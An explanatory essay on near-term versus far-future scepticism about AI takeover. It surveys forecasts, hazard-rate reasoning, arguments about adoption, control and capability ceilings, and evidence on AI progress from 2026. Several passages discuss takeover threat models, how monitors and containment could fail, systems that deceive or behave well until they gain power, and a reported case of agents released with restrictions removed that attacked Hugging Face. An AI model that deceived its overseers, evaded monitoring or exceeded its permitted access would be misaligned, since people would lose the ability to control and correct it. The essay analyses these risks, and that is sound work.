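# Near-Term and Far-Future Scepticism about AI Takeover

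## What do near-term and far-future sceptics each deny?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, and humans cannot reverse it. Some researchers count it among the gravest dangers of this century. Others think it very unlikely, but they doubt different things. Many doubt only that machines will be capable of it within the next few years. Some doubt that machines will ever be capable of it, or would ever try. Others have no firm view on either point but see nothing useful to do about it today.

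In everyday argument, people often combine these doubts and say that a takeover need not concern us because it is not coming soon. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described an older debate of this form about advanced AI in general in the first post of her Substack newsletter. One side thought that an enormously consequential technology might arrive within a couple of decades and wanted to prepare. The other side answered, in her paraphrase, "No it won't, so that would be a waste of time." Toner thought both positions were sensible at the time, but her larger point was that "long timelines" now means a much shorter wait than it once did.

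The inference joins three claims that need separate support. The first is that AI systems will not take over by a stated year, such as 2035. The second is that they will never take over. The third is that nothing anyone could do now about a takeover is worth the effort.

If a takeover can never happen, then it will not happen by 2035, but one that has not happened by 2035 could still happen in 2060. A sceptic who is right about 2035 therefore needs a further claim about the later period to conclude that a takeover can never happen, for example that no machine can reach the necessary ability, or that people will always be able to stop one that does.

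The claim about action needs premises about something other than when machines will become dangerous. A sceptic might argue that present efforts will have lost their effect by the time the danger arrives, or that people nearer the time will have long enough to deal with it and will do so better. A sceptic might also think the chance of a takeover is too small to justify taking money and talent away from other problems. The claim about action could be true even if the claim about the date were false. For example, if a takeover were certain next year and nobody could prevent it, there would be nothing worth doing about it.

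Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted more than thirty objections to worrying about AI into six groups, and the three claims fall into different ones. He placed "Too Far" among the objections about priorities, "Superintelligence is Impossible" among the technical objections, and "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" among those about safety work. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, opposes the sceptics but states "Too Far" fairly. The objector accepts that superintelligent machines may be dangerous, but argues that effort spent on them now is wasted because they are hundreds if not thousands of years away.

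Yampolskiy disputes the sceptic's date by replying that there is some chance the machines will come early. He adds that safety methods may take even longer to develop than the machines. The second point is stronger because it applies even if the sceptic has the date right, but it depends on a guess about how hard the safety work will be.

Sceptics who name no date are harder to classify. In 2009 the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. In conclusions quoted by Yampolskiy, the panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The wording could refer to the next few decades or to all time.

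### The basic terms

Near-term sceptics think an AI takeover is very unlikely within a stated short period, such as ten years. Far-future sceptics think a takeover is very unlikely at any time. Both views are about takeover, but forecasters often give estimates for some other event.

One such event is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Every takeover, as defined above, is an existential catastrophe, since people could not regain control. But a war or an engineered disease could end humanity without an AI takeover.

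Transformative AI is AI that could change civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did, or take over if it had the wrong aims. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A superintelligent system would be transformative, but a less capable one could be too. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, gives the example of a fairly narrow program that searches arrangements of atoms and finds a way to manufacture things with atomic precision. He regards even this program as an existential threat.

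Many writers prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) but disagree about its meaning. Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reserves it for something that could affect the world as deeply as humanity has, and in the same way, by developing methods for figuring things out and then using the results to build powerful things. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), uses it for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

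A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. Alexander puts the chance of AGI, as he defines it, at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A takeover requires AI capable of it, so the chance of a takeover by any date can be far lower than the chance of transformative AI by then, but not higher. A person can therefore be a near-term sceptic because they think AI will not be capable enough in time, or because they think it will be but people will keep control of it.

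### Horizon, cumulative probability and hazard rate

Each of Alexander's percentages comes with a year, called the horizon. The percentage is a cumulative probability, the chance that the forecast event happens at any time up to the horizon. A cumulative probability never falls as the horizon moves later. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet.

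Suppose that the hazard of a takeover is 0.5% a year and never changes. The chance of getting through one year without a takeover is then 0.995, and the chance of getting through *n* years is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times. The cumulative probability over *n* years is what remains:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

Over ten years this comes to about 5%, and over a hundred years to about 39%. It passes 50% after about 138 years. Someone who believed this could reasonably call a takeover very unlikely in the next decade but not in the next century, only because the century is longer.

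The hazard need not be constant, however. Two forecasters might both start from 0.5% a year for the first decade. One expects researchers to find ideas that are now missing, so she raises the rate to 2% a year from then on, which gives about 85% for the whole century. The other expects people to get steadily better at controlling machines, so he halves the rate every decade. His figure for the century is just under 10%, and it stays below 10% over any longer horizon. A third person, who thinks a takeover impossible, would put the risk at zero over any horizon. A low figure for ten years therefore does not settle the figure for a hundred, though the arithmetic cannot show which of the three is right.

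Actual forecasts vary in the same way. Alexander's numbers imply a nearly flat hazard for the arrival of AGI after 2027, at about 6% a year both up to 2034 and from then to 2045. Abram Demski, a researcher with much shorter timelines, expects a sharp drop. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Demski, Benson-Tilsen asked whether Demski's yearly probability would fall a great deal if AGI had not come within five years, or stay at something like 10%, as if drawing from the same urn each year. Demski said it would fall, because spending on computing clusters is growing exponentially and cannot keep doing so beyond 2030 "without something quite extreme happening". He was referring to the yearly chance of superintelligence, which he described as AI that "can do almost anything better than humans can".

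Some forecasters who rate the danger from AI in this century as very low give a far higher probability when the question covers the next thousand years. Readers can therefore infer very little about a person's view of AI from a probability with no time horizon.

### Four positions

If we separate the near term from later periods, there are four combinations of worry and doubt.

| Position | Takeover in the next ten years | Takeover in later decades and centuries | A typical reason |
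|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about both | A serious risk | Still a serious risk, if it has not happened | Capable machines may come soon, and nobody has a reliable way to control them at any date |
| Doubtful of both | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Machines will never have the ability or the inclination, or people will always be able to stop them |
| Doubtful of the near term only | Very unlikely | A serious risk | Today's methods lack something that later research may well supply |
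| Worried mainly about the near term | A serious risk | Much less likely | Later generations will be better prepared |

People who doubt that an AI takeover will happen in either the near term or the far future can easily move from "not soon" to "not our concern", since on their view no later danger remains. People who doubt only the near term accept that the danger is real but distant. To reach the same conclusion, they would also have to show that nothing done today can help with it.

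People who worry mainly about the near term think the dangerous years are those in which powerful machines exist and nobody yet knows how to control them. If humanity gets through those years, they expect later generations to have tested methods and working institutions, which will lower the risk. Someone who thinks this way could agree with a far-future sceptic about 2150 but disagree about 2030. Demski's curve also falls over time, but his reason is unrelated to how well people have prepared. He expects slower growth in computing to make superintelligence less likely to arrive in any given year.

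The science educator behind the YouTube channel Primer, who goes by Justin Helps, doubts AI takeover only in the near term. In *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, Liron Shapira interviewed him about his "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction. He put it at only 5% by 2040, which on its own would make him sound like a sceptic, but at 70% by 2100. Those figures imply an annual risk of roughly a third of a percent up to 2040 and nearly 2% after that.

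### Benson-Tilsen's forecast

Benson-Tilsen set out the same combination at greater length, with reasons. In July 2023 he gave a 3% to 10% probability of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, and 40% to 45% in the 45 or so years after that. His median was around 2075, with a long tail beyond it to allow for a collapse of civilisation, AGI being extremely hard to build, and a small chance that humanity agrees to hold off for a long time. Adding the two ranges gives 43% to 55% by the early 2080s, which fits his median. The implied hazard starts at well under 1% a year and rises to between 1% and 1.5%.

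He expects the rate to rise because he thinks AGI depends on a set of significant ideas about intelligence, some of which nobody has had yet. He does not know how many are missing, so the gap could be only a couple of decades. He also thought researchers in 2023 were "distracted", which would leave more of the relevant work for later. He had little faith in the figures and wrote that he had almost no idea how much more understanding was needed.

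These are probabilities of AGI, not of takeover. For Benson-Tilsen the difference is small, because he thinks no current idea would make an AGI safe and that everyone would die if one arrived. A reader more hopeful about controlling AGI could accept his dates and still think a takeover much less likely.

He has since revised the forecast very little. In a later comment beneath the post, he wrote that he still "basically" thought all of it. In another exchange there, he put the chance of AGI by 2045 at around 20%, close to what the 2023 ranges imply. Debating with Demski in July 2025, he gave less than a 4% chance that the work then under way at OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by 2030. That figure excludes other routes to AGI, but it is consistent with the low end of his original range. He defended his timelines again in November 2025 on the podcast Doom Debates (2025), in the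 episode "Is AGI Really Decades Away?". When a reader asked whether his timelines were still so long, he replied that his median was definitely after 2035, a much weaker claim than his earlier "around 2075". He said his views had changed little and added that he had meant to assume no pause in research.

He doubts the near-term case but still takes the danger seriously. He thinks nobody could make AGI safe within five years, so people who cannot help if it comes that soon should work on what would help if it arrives in twenty or fifty years. He complains that funders who expect AGI within a decade give such projects no money.

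## Which reasons for doubt still hold for more capable machines?

Benson-Tilsen doubts that AGI is near because he thinks researchers lack some of the ideas it needs. That reason would no longer apply once someone had those ideas. A sceptic who thinks no machine could ever be much more capable than people has a reason for doubt that would apply in any century.

In a 2023 survey, Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean grouped sceptical arguments by the type of mistake they thought each one contained, which assumes from the start that the arguments are wrong. A fairer way to sort them is by how far into the future they would still apply if they were sound. Some arguments concern the AI systems that exist now, others concern the society that would have to adopt and supervise better ones, and a few concern any machine at all. The test for each argument is whether several decades of ordinary research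 and adoption would be enough to defeat it.

### Limits of present systems

Present AI systems sometimes fail at tasks that any competent person can do. Two camps that disagree sharply about the pace of AI agreed on this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025. The camps were Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI systems still could not reliably book a flight to Paris. They wrote that a system can do well on average and still do far worse than any human in its worst cases.

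Unreliability matters for takeover because a takeover would presumably need a long series of steps, with people trying to stop it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from an error would complete a hundred steps only 37% of the time. If its error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, it would succeed about 90% of the time. A strong argument from unreliability can therefore become weak with the next generation of machines.

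Present systems also learn little from doing a job. A language model can pick up only a limited set of new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. A system that could not learn from experience would struggle against opponents who could.

A sceptic can strengthen these points by tying them to the method used to build AI instead of the current product. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, does so in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He thinks that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough to produce superintelligence, which he considers "many, many key technical innovations away", if it is possible at all. If he is right about language models, the danger from superintelligence is delayed until researchers find a method that can produce it. That danger would never arise if superintelligence were impossible, but Newport says only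 that nobody knows whether it is possible.

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) recalls a dinner that OpenAI held in San Francisco in 2019 to discuss the implications of its new language model, GPT-2. He went as Google's representative, intending to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, as he expected, but he now thinks he was "right for the wrong reasons", because only the model's incompetence made it harmless. The guests who worried about what later tools of that kind might do had the better argument. To reassure them, Carlini would have needed a reason that did not depend on GPT-2's weakness.

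Every argument in this group depends on flaws that ordinary research could fix, and both camps in the joint statement see the question as when that will happen. The *AI 2027* camp expects a fix probably within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. In a 2026 note on whether AI could take over AI research, Narayanan mentioned his own team's finding that agents lack creativity and judgment but did not rely on it, because developers might soon overcome those limits.

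### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument would also apply to machines much more capable than today's. They made it in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades.

They divide what people often call "AI progress" into methods, applications and adoption. Methods are techniques such as large language models, which researchers can sometimes improve very quickly. Applications are the products that firms build with those methods. Adoption happens when people and organisations change how they work to use the products. They think the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people use it, so sudden progress in methods would not bring sudden change in the world.

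Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little to raise measured productivity. The gains came when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. AI use looked similarly shallow in the August 2024 figures they cite. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

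They expect adoption to be even slower where errors have serious consequences. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. One reason for such caution is that complex models can fail in ways their developers do not foresee. The company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, appeared accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is not yet known when a prediction would be useful.

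A second limit is how fast AI can learn from the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, with better software allowing more driving and more driving producing better data, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough to justify a larger one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit to apply to any knowledge that requires experiments on people, from drug testing to economic policy.

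The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, replied that the boldest users set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution deciding that they should, though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis predictor. The users who matter most in the project's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and use their newest models at once.

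The project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Self-driving cars have needed two decades, probably because present AI learns much less from each example than a person does. The project sees no reason why future systems should keep this limitation, or stop improving once they learn as efficiently as people.

That reply works better for driving than for drug trials, where the wait depends on how long a treatment takes to act in the body. But neither kind of delay offers much protection against takeover. A regulator can hold back a firm that asks for approval, but a machine acting against human wishes would act without seeking approval. A takeover would also not need AI to be in general use, since it might begin in one company.

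Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a system inside a company has no power over anything outside it, but that depends on how well the company contains it. In the summer of 2026, according to Newport, OpenAI gave a large number of agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and released them into "poorly fenced digital wilds" to get a result on a hacking test. This led to a series of attacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Newport considers this negligence and expects more such mischief, but no catastrophe. Even so, the harm came from an experiment during development and involved no customer.

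The argument from slow adoption predicts only a delay of decades, so it will stop holding once those decades have passed, just as factories did eventually electrify. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, saying in the Asterisk statement that AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks. But they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

### Economic and physical bottlenecks

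A related argument is that machines will need people as long as any essential task still depends on human work. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies this to economic growth. Televisions became cheaper as factories improved, but health care and education did not, so they took up a larger share of spending. In the same way, tasks that resist automation hold back the whole economy. The essay draws on work by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, who found that automating most tasks affects growth very differently from automating all of them.

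The argument concerns growth, but a sceptic can adapt it to takeover. AI systems run on chips and electricity, and people build the factories, mine the ores and repair the power lines. A system that got rid of those people would soon stop working. A system that must keep running to achieve its goals therefore has a reason not to cause human extinction. This does not rule out a takeover, because a system that controlled governments or payrolls could keep those people working.

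The protection could also stay nearly complete while machines took over nine-tenths of the necessary work, then disappear as they learned the rest. Ordinary progress in robotics might eventually remove it, but that would take a long time. The AI Futures Project concedes that the barriers are higher in industry than in office work, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories, but does not consider them insurmountable.

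### Regulation and monitoring

Narayanan and Kapoor make a safety argument as well as an argument from delay. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so a reader could accept one and reject the other. The safety argument is that people can keep control of AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and they think this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

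Most of the means of control come from older branches of engineering. Auditors examine an AI system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitors watch it at work and bring in a person when it behaves unexpectedly. A circuit breaker stops it automatically when it crosses a preset limit, and the principle of least privilege limits its access to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win the business.

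They expect firms to use these measures because poorly controlled AI is bad for business, and expect regulators to act where that motive fails. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and came to lead the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Their counter-example is social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms caused, and regulators have been slow to act. A system that concealed its aims would be more like social media, since nobody could trace the harm to it until late.

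The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI is near human ability, and that they might work indefinitely if AI never got much further. It compares using them against far more capable systems to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Organisations facing such opponents also check whether their own staff are secretly working for the other side, and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

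The strongest reply available to Narayanan and Kapoor is that supervisors improve too. Advances in AI help people detect deception as well as helping machines deceive, and developers can examine the inside of a system in a way that no investigator can examine a suspected spy. If supervision improved as fast as the machines did, it could in principle work indefinitely. But Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, where a takeover might be easiest, because they say it involves secret capabilities and different pressures.

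Supervision could fail because machines learned to defeat it or because people gave it up, for instance under pressure from competitors. Decades of ordinary development could lead to either but need not. Narayanan argues that greater capability need not make AI systems less safe as long as people have enough opportunities to check what the systems are doing. But he thinks people might lose control under "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, which he calls "where this balance of agency can break". He regards that loop as a better target for regulation than computing power.

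### The restatement of November 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave recursive self-improvement little attention. They thought the main limits on AI's power lie outside the machine, in institutions and the physical world, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. In a passage quoted in the Asterisk statement, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone achieved such self-improvement. By July 2026 this exception had become part of the thesis, when Narayanan (2026) defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, as correct and useful "unless and until" there is a future discontinuity such as self-improvement.

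Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position most fully with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announced a research organisation, STABL, and set out the views behind it. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of social transformation to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will remove all such obstacles and people who want to keep existing institutions as they are.

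They now intend to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and look for early warnings. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which suggests they don't think the result is permanent.

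The restated sceptical case depends more on society and less on the machines. A reader who accepts all of it should expect very capable AI to be widely available while the world is still adapting to it. Kapoor and colleagues respond with a broad set of defences, including alignment and society's ability to withstand shocks, which is the most neglected. None of this is a claim that machines could never take control.

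The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), who is broadly sympathetic to this kind of scepticism, similarly argued in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the best sceptical arguments show at most that change will be slower, more uneven and less extreme than believers in imminent superintelligence expect, not that they are wrong about its direction. He also thinks a responsible sceptic should not assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy.

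### Intelligence and power

One argument that would apply to any machine, however advanced, is that intelligence is not power. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and think power is what matters for AI's impact. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have vastly more power because of better knowledge and tools. By the same reasoning, a brilliant machine without money, legal authority or access to equipment can do very little.

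Narayanan and Kapoor picture a loss of control as the end of a chain in which growing capability leads to growing power, which leads to disaster. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but want to keep capable systems from becoming powerful. People worried about superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will inevitably become powerful, so they try to make sure that powerful systems will be benign.

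The distinction between intelligence and power holds for any machine, but a machine that lacks power now could gain it later. A capable system might do so by breaking into computers or persuading people. Firms and governments might also give it power freely, since they have reasons to delegate more work to whatever does it best. Decades of such ordinary delegation could put machines in charge of a great deal without any dramatic event. The distinction is therefore a reason to doubt a takeover in the far future only if people keep limiting what they delegate.

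### A ceiling near human ability

Narayanan and Kapoor also regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They doubt that anyone can rank minds on a single scale. More importantly, they compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI alone is more intelligent. They accept that machines far surpass people at chess, where speed of calculation is decisive. But they think chance limits anyone's performance in many other areas, and that people are already near that limit. They have based a testable prediction about forecasting political events on this view.

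The AI Futures Project answered the first point with a joke from *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. Size is also hard to define, since a long thin snake might count as larger or smaller than a person, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger than both. The project accepts that chance limits performance in some fields but sees no reason for that limit to be at the human level. Exceptional people keep surpassing the previous best, and better tools raise it further. The project wrote that treating the present record as the maximum would be like learning that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

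In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this misses their point, because they had never assumed that biology fixes human ability. They argued that better AI also makes people more capable, so human and AI ability both rise.

That defence makes the ceiling depend on a person adding something to what the machine could do alone. They concede that a person can hardly do better at chess than defer to the machine. If more tasks became like chess, the combined team would lose its advantage even though no one had refuted a principle. The comparison also assumes that the AI helping the humans is on their side. If the assistants shared the aims of the system they were meant to check, adding them to the human team would not help.

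### Machines without aims

Sceptics also argue that machines need not have aims of their own. Evolution gave people a drive to survive and dominate, they reason, but engineers need not build one into machines. They conclude that a machine without that drive would not seize control, however capable it became.

The usual objection is that seeking power could be a means to almost any goal. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor think no such system would get that far. They argue that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. This is a good answer for systems that make their mistakes openly, but a weaker one for systems that behave well until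 they have enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard deception as an engineering problem.

They also signed the Asterisk statement, which predicts that AIs on the current path will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests do not detect. If so, designers do not fully control what their machines end up pursuing. Some designers may not even want a harmless machine. The claim that machines need not have aims is much weaker than the claim that they never will, and each new developer or generation of systems is another chance for the stronger claim to prove false.

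### Which arguments do optimists use?

Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong looked for the points on which optimists and pessimists about AI disagree. Their paper, *Why They Disagree* (first posted in December 2025, revised in September 2026), covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break what each guest said about AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately, a third combined their answers, and human coders checked a sample.

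The researchers classed each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. They had the models supply premises that speakers left unstated. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for incompatible premises. They marked a disagreement as "root" if it would remain even if the others were resolved.

They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Claims about causes made up about 40% of the root disagreements and forecasts about 26%, both well above their share of the premises. Claims about present facts made up 19%, about half their share of the premises. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of the technology, and both regarded human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether capability would arrive gradually enough for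 safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

One of the main optimistic arguments about existential risk, made by ten speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. This supports no conclusion about later decades, and for guests who spoke in 2018, some of the near term has already passed. Another main argument, which appeared in six chains of reasoning, is not tied to any period. It holds that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do harm, because it is designed by people and did not evolve.

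The numbers are small and come from one host's guests. They measure how often people make an argument on air, not whether it is sound. But if these guests are at all typical, some people who sound confident that AI will not destroy humanity are giving a reason that applies only to the next few years.

### What would support far-future scepticism?

Far-future sceptics need an argument that still holds once machines are reliable, people use them everywhere and robots can maintain the power stations. At that point, the limits of present systems, slow adoption and physical bottlenecks are no longer reasons for doubt.

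A ceiling on machine ability would still be a reason for doubt about more capable machines, but it would not be enough to rule out a takeover. The Asterisk statement defines "strong AGI" as systems that match top humans at learning, adapting and working together, and do so faster and more cheaply. A ceiling at the level of the best humans would allow such systems to exist in very large numbers. A sceptic would also have to show that people and trustworthy AI systems together would always be stronger than them.

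The arguments above support the claim that engineers can avoid giving machines aims that conflict with ours. They do not support the stronger claim that machines could not have such aims, which would make an AI takeover close to impossible by definition and so establish far-future scepticism. The sceptic must therefore also assume that every developer will avoid giving machines such aims, or that other people will contain the machines that have them.

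The remaining reason for doubt is that humans might keep lasting control of the machines, and it is the one most supported by practical engineering. Such control would justify far-future scepticism even if superintelligence were possible and some machines had dangerous aims, but it would have to hold every year. If supervision had a constant 0.1% chance of failing irreversibly each year, the cumulative chance of failure would be about 10% over a century and 39% over five centuries. A far-future sceptic who relies on control therefore needs a reason to expect the failure rate to keep falling as machines improve. Better tools for detecting deception might be such a reason, if the advances that produce them help supervisors more than they help the machines.

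## Is AI progress slow now?

A common reason for doubting that a takeover will come soon is the belief that AI is improving slowly. By December 2026, this was plainly false for tasks whose answers a computer can check. It was closer to the truth for open-ended research, and closer still for the economy, where AI's effect on productivity remained hard to see. People who disagree about the pace of AI are often looking at different evidence.

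### Capability

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had calculated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain would take about four months. The new record was above the trend.

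Benchmark scores can rise without AI becoming much more useful. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of bar exam takers, but Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, thought this showed very little about its ability to practise law. Exams test knowledge of the subject, while much of a lawyer's work, such as preparing a filing, has no single right answer for an examiner to mark.

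That objection is weaker when AI solves a problem that experts wanted solved for its own sake. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Nobody could have trained a model on the answer, because it wasn't yet known. But a computer could check whether a solution was correct, and AI has improved fastest on problems of that type.

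### AI research by AI

Many forecasts of superintelligence within a few years assume that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

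The CRUX project, whose team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, found much less ability when it gave agents whole research questions (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Most earlier tests had either used tasks that a program could score or relied on conference reviewers to judge AI-written papers. The CRUX team distrusted conference reviews because they are so inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran its review process twice on the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected on a second try.

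The team instead took the central questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so that agents could not look up the findings. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model expects. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, graphics processors for experiments and full access to the web. Researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

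They rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the researchers', but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. They responded mostly by adding caveats.

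The agents did complete all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers that kept crashing. In a survey before the experiment, nine of the eleven team collaborators who answered on this point had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

The CRUX study's two papers are a tiny sample. The graders were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. These facts about the graders probably didn't turn good papers into such clear rejections, and an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol later failed in similar ways on one of the questions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan call the findings tentative and acknowledge being known for a particular position in this debate. The study also tested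 models from the middle of 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger ones since.

The CRUX result is compatible with Anthropic's 26%. Much of the work at an AI company consists of engineering, or of improving something that staff can measure, and an agent could lead a good deal of that without being able to choose a research direction. The disagreement is over how far such work can go without the open-ended part. AI as Normal Technology invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

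1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose agents do some share of AI research a hundred times faster than people. If that share is half, AI research as a whole goes only about twice as fast, but if it is 99%, it goes about fifty times as fast. Nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of the share, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at the frontier depends on open-ended research.

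### Reliability on easy tasks

The best models also still make mistakes on tasks that are trivial compared with proving the Riemann hypothesis. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that researchers at Google built from such mistakes. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task.

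The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On a much stricter measure, a model passes a family of four versions of a question only if it answers every version correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure. If errors had fallen at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would have passed only about 61% of the families, so each model's errors cluster in particular questions. About 73% of the wrong answers across all the models involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

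The choice of questions made the models look worse than they would on everyday tasks. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed and at least three out of four people had solved. Even so, individual people were right only 91% of the time on the original version of each question, below the best models' single-try score. Nobody tested whether one person could get sixteen right in a row.

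These results support the claim that present systems are unreliable, but more narrowly than sceptics often suggest. Most of the remaining weakness is in interpreting images, which matters a great deal for a factory robot but probably much less for a system that works by writing code.

### Adoption and economic effect

AI's effect on the wider economy is the best evidence for slow change. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on AI, so they would appear even if the finished data centres did nothing useful. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

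The gains from AI may also be held up in software, one of the industries where people use it most. In October 2026 Ars Technica reported a study of coding agents, summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Programmers who used the agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review what the agents wrote.

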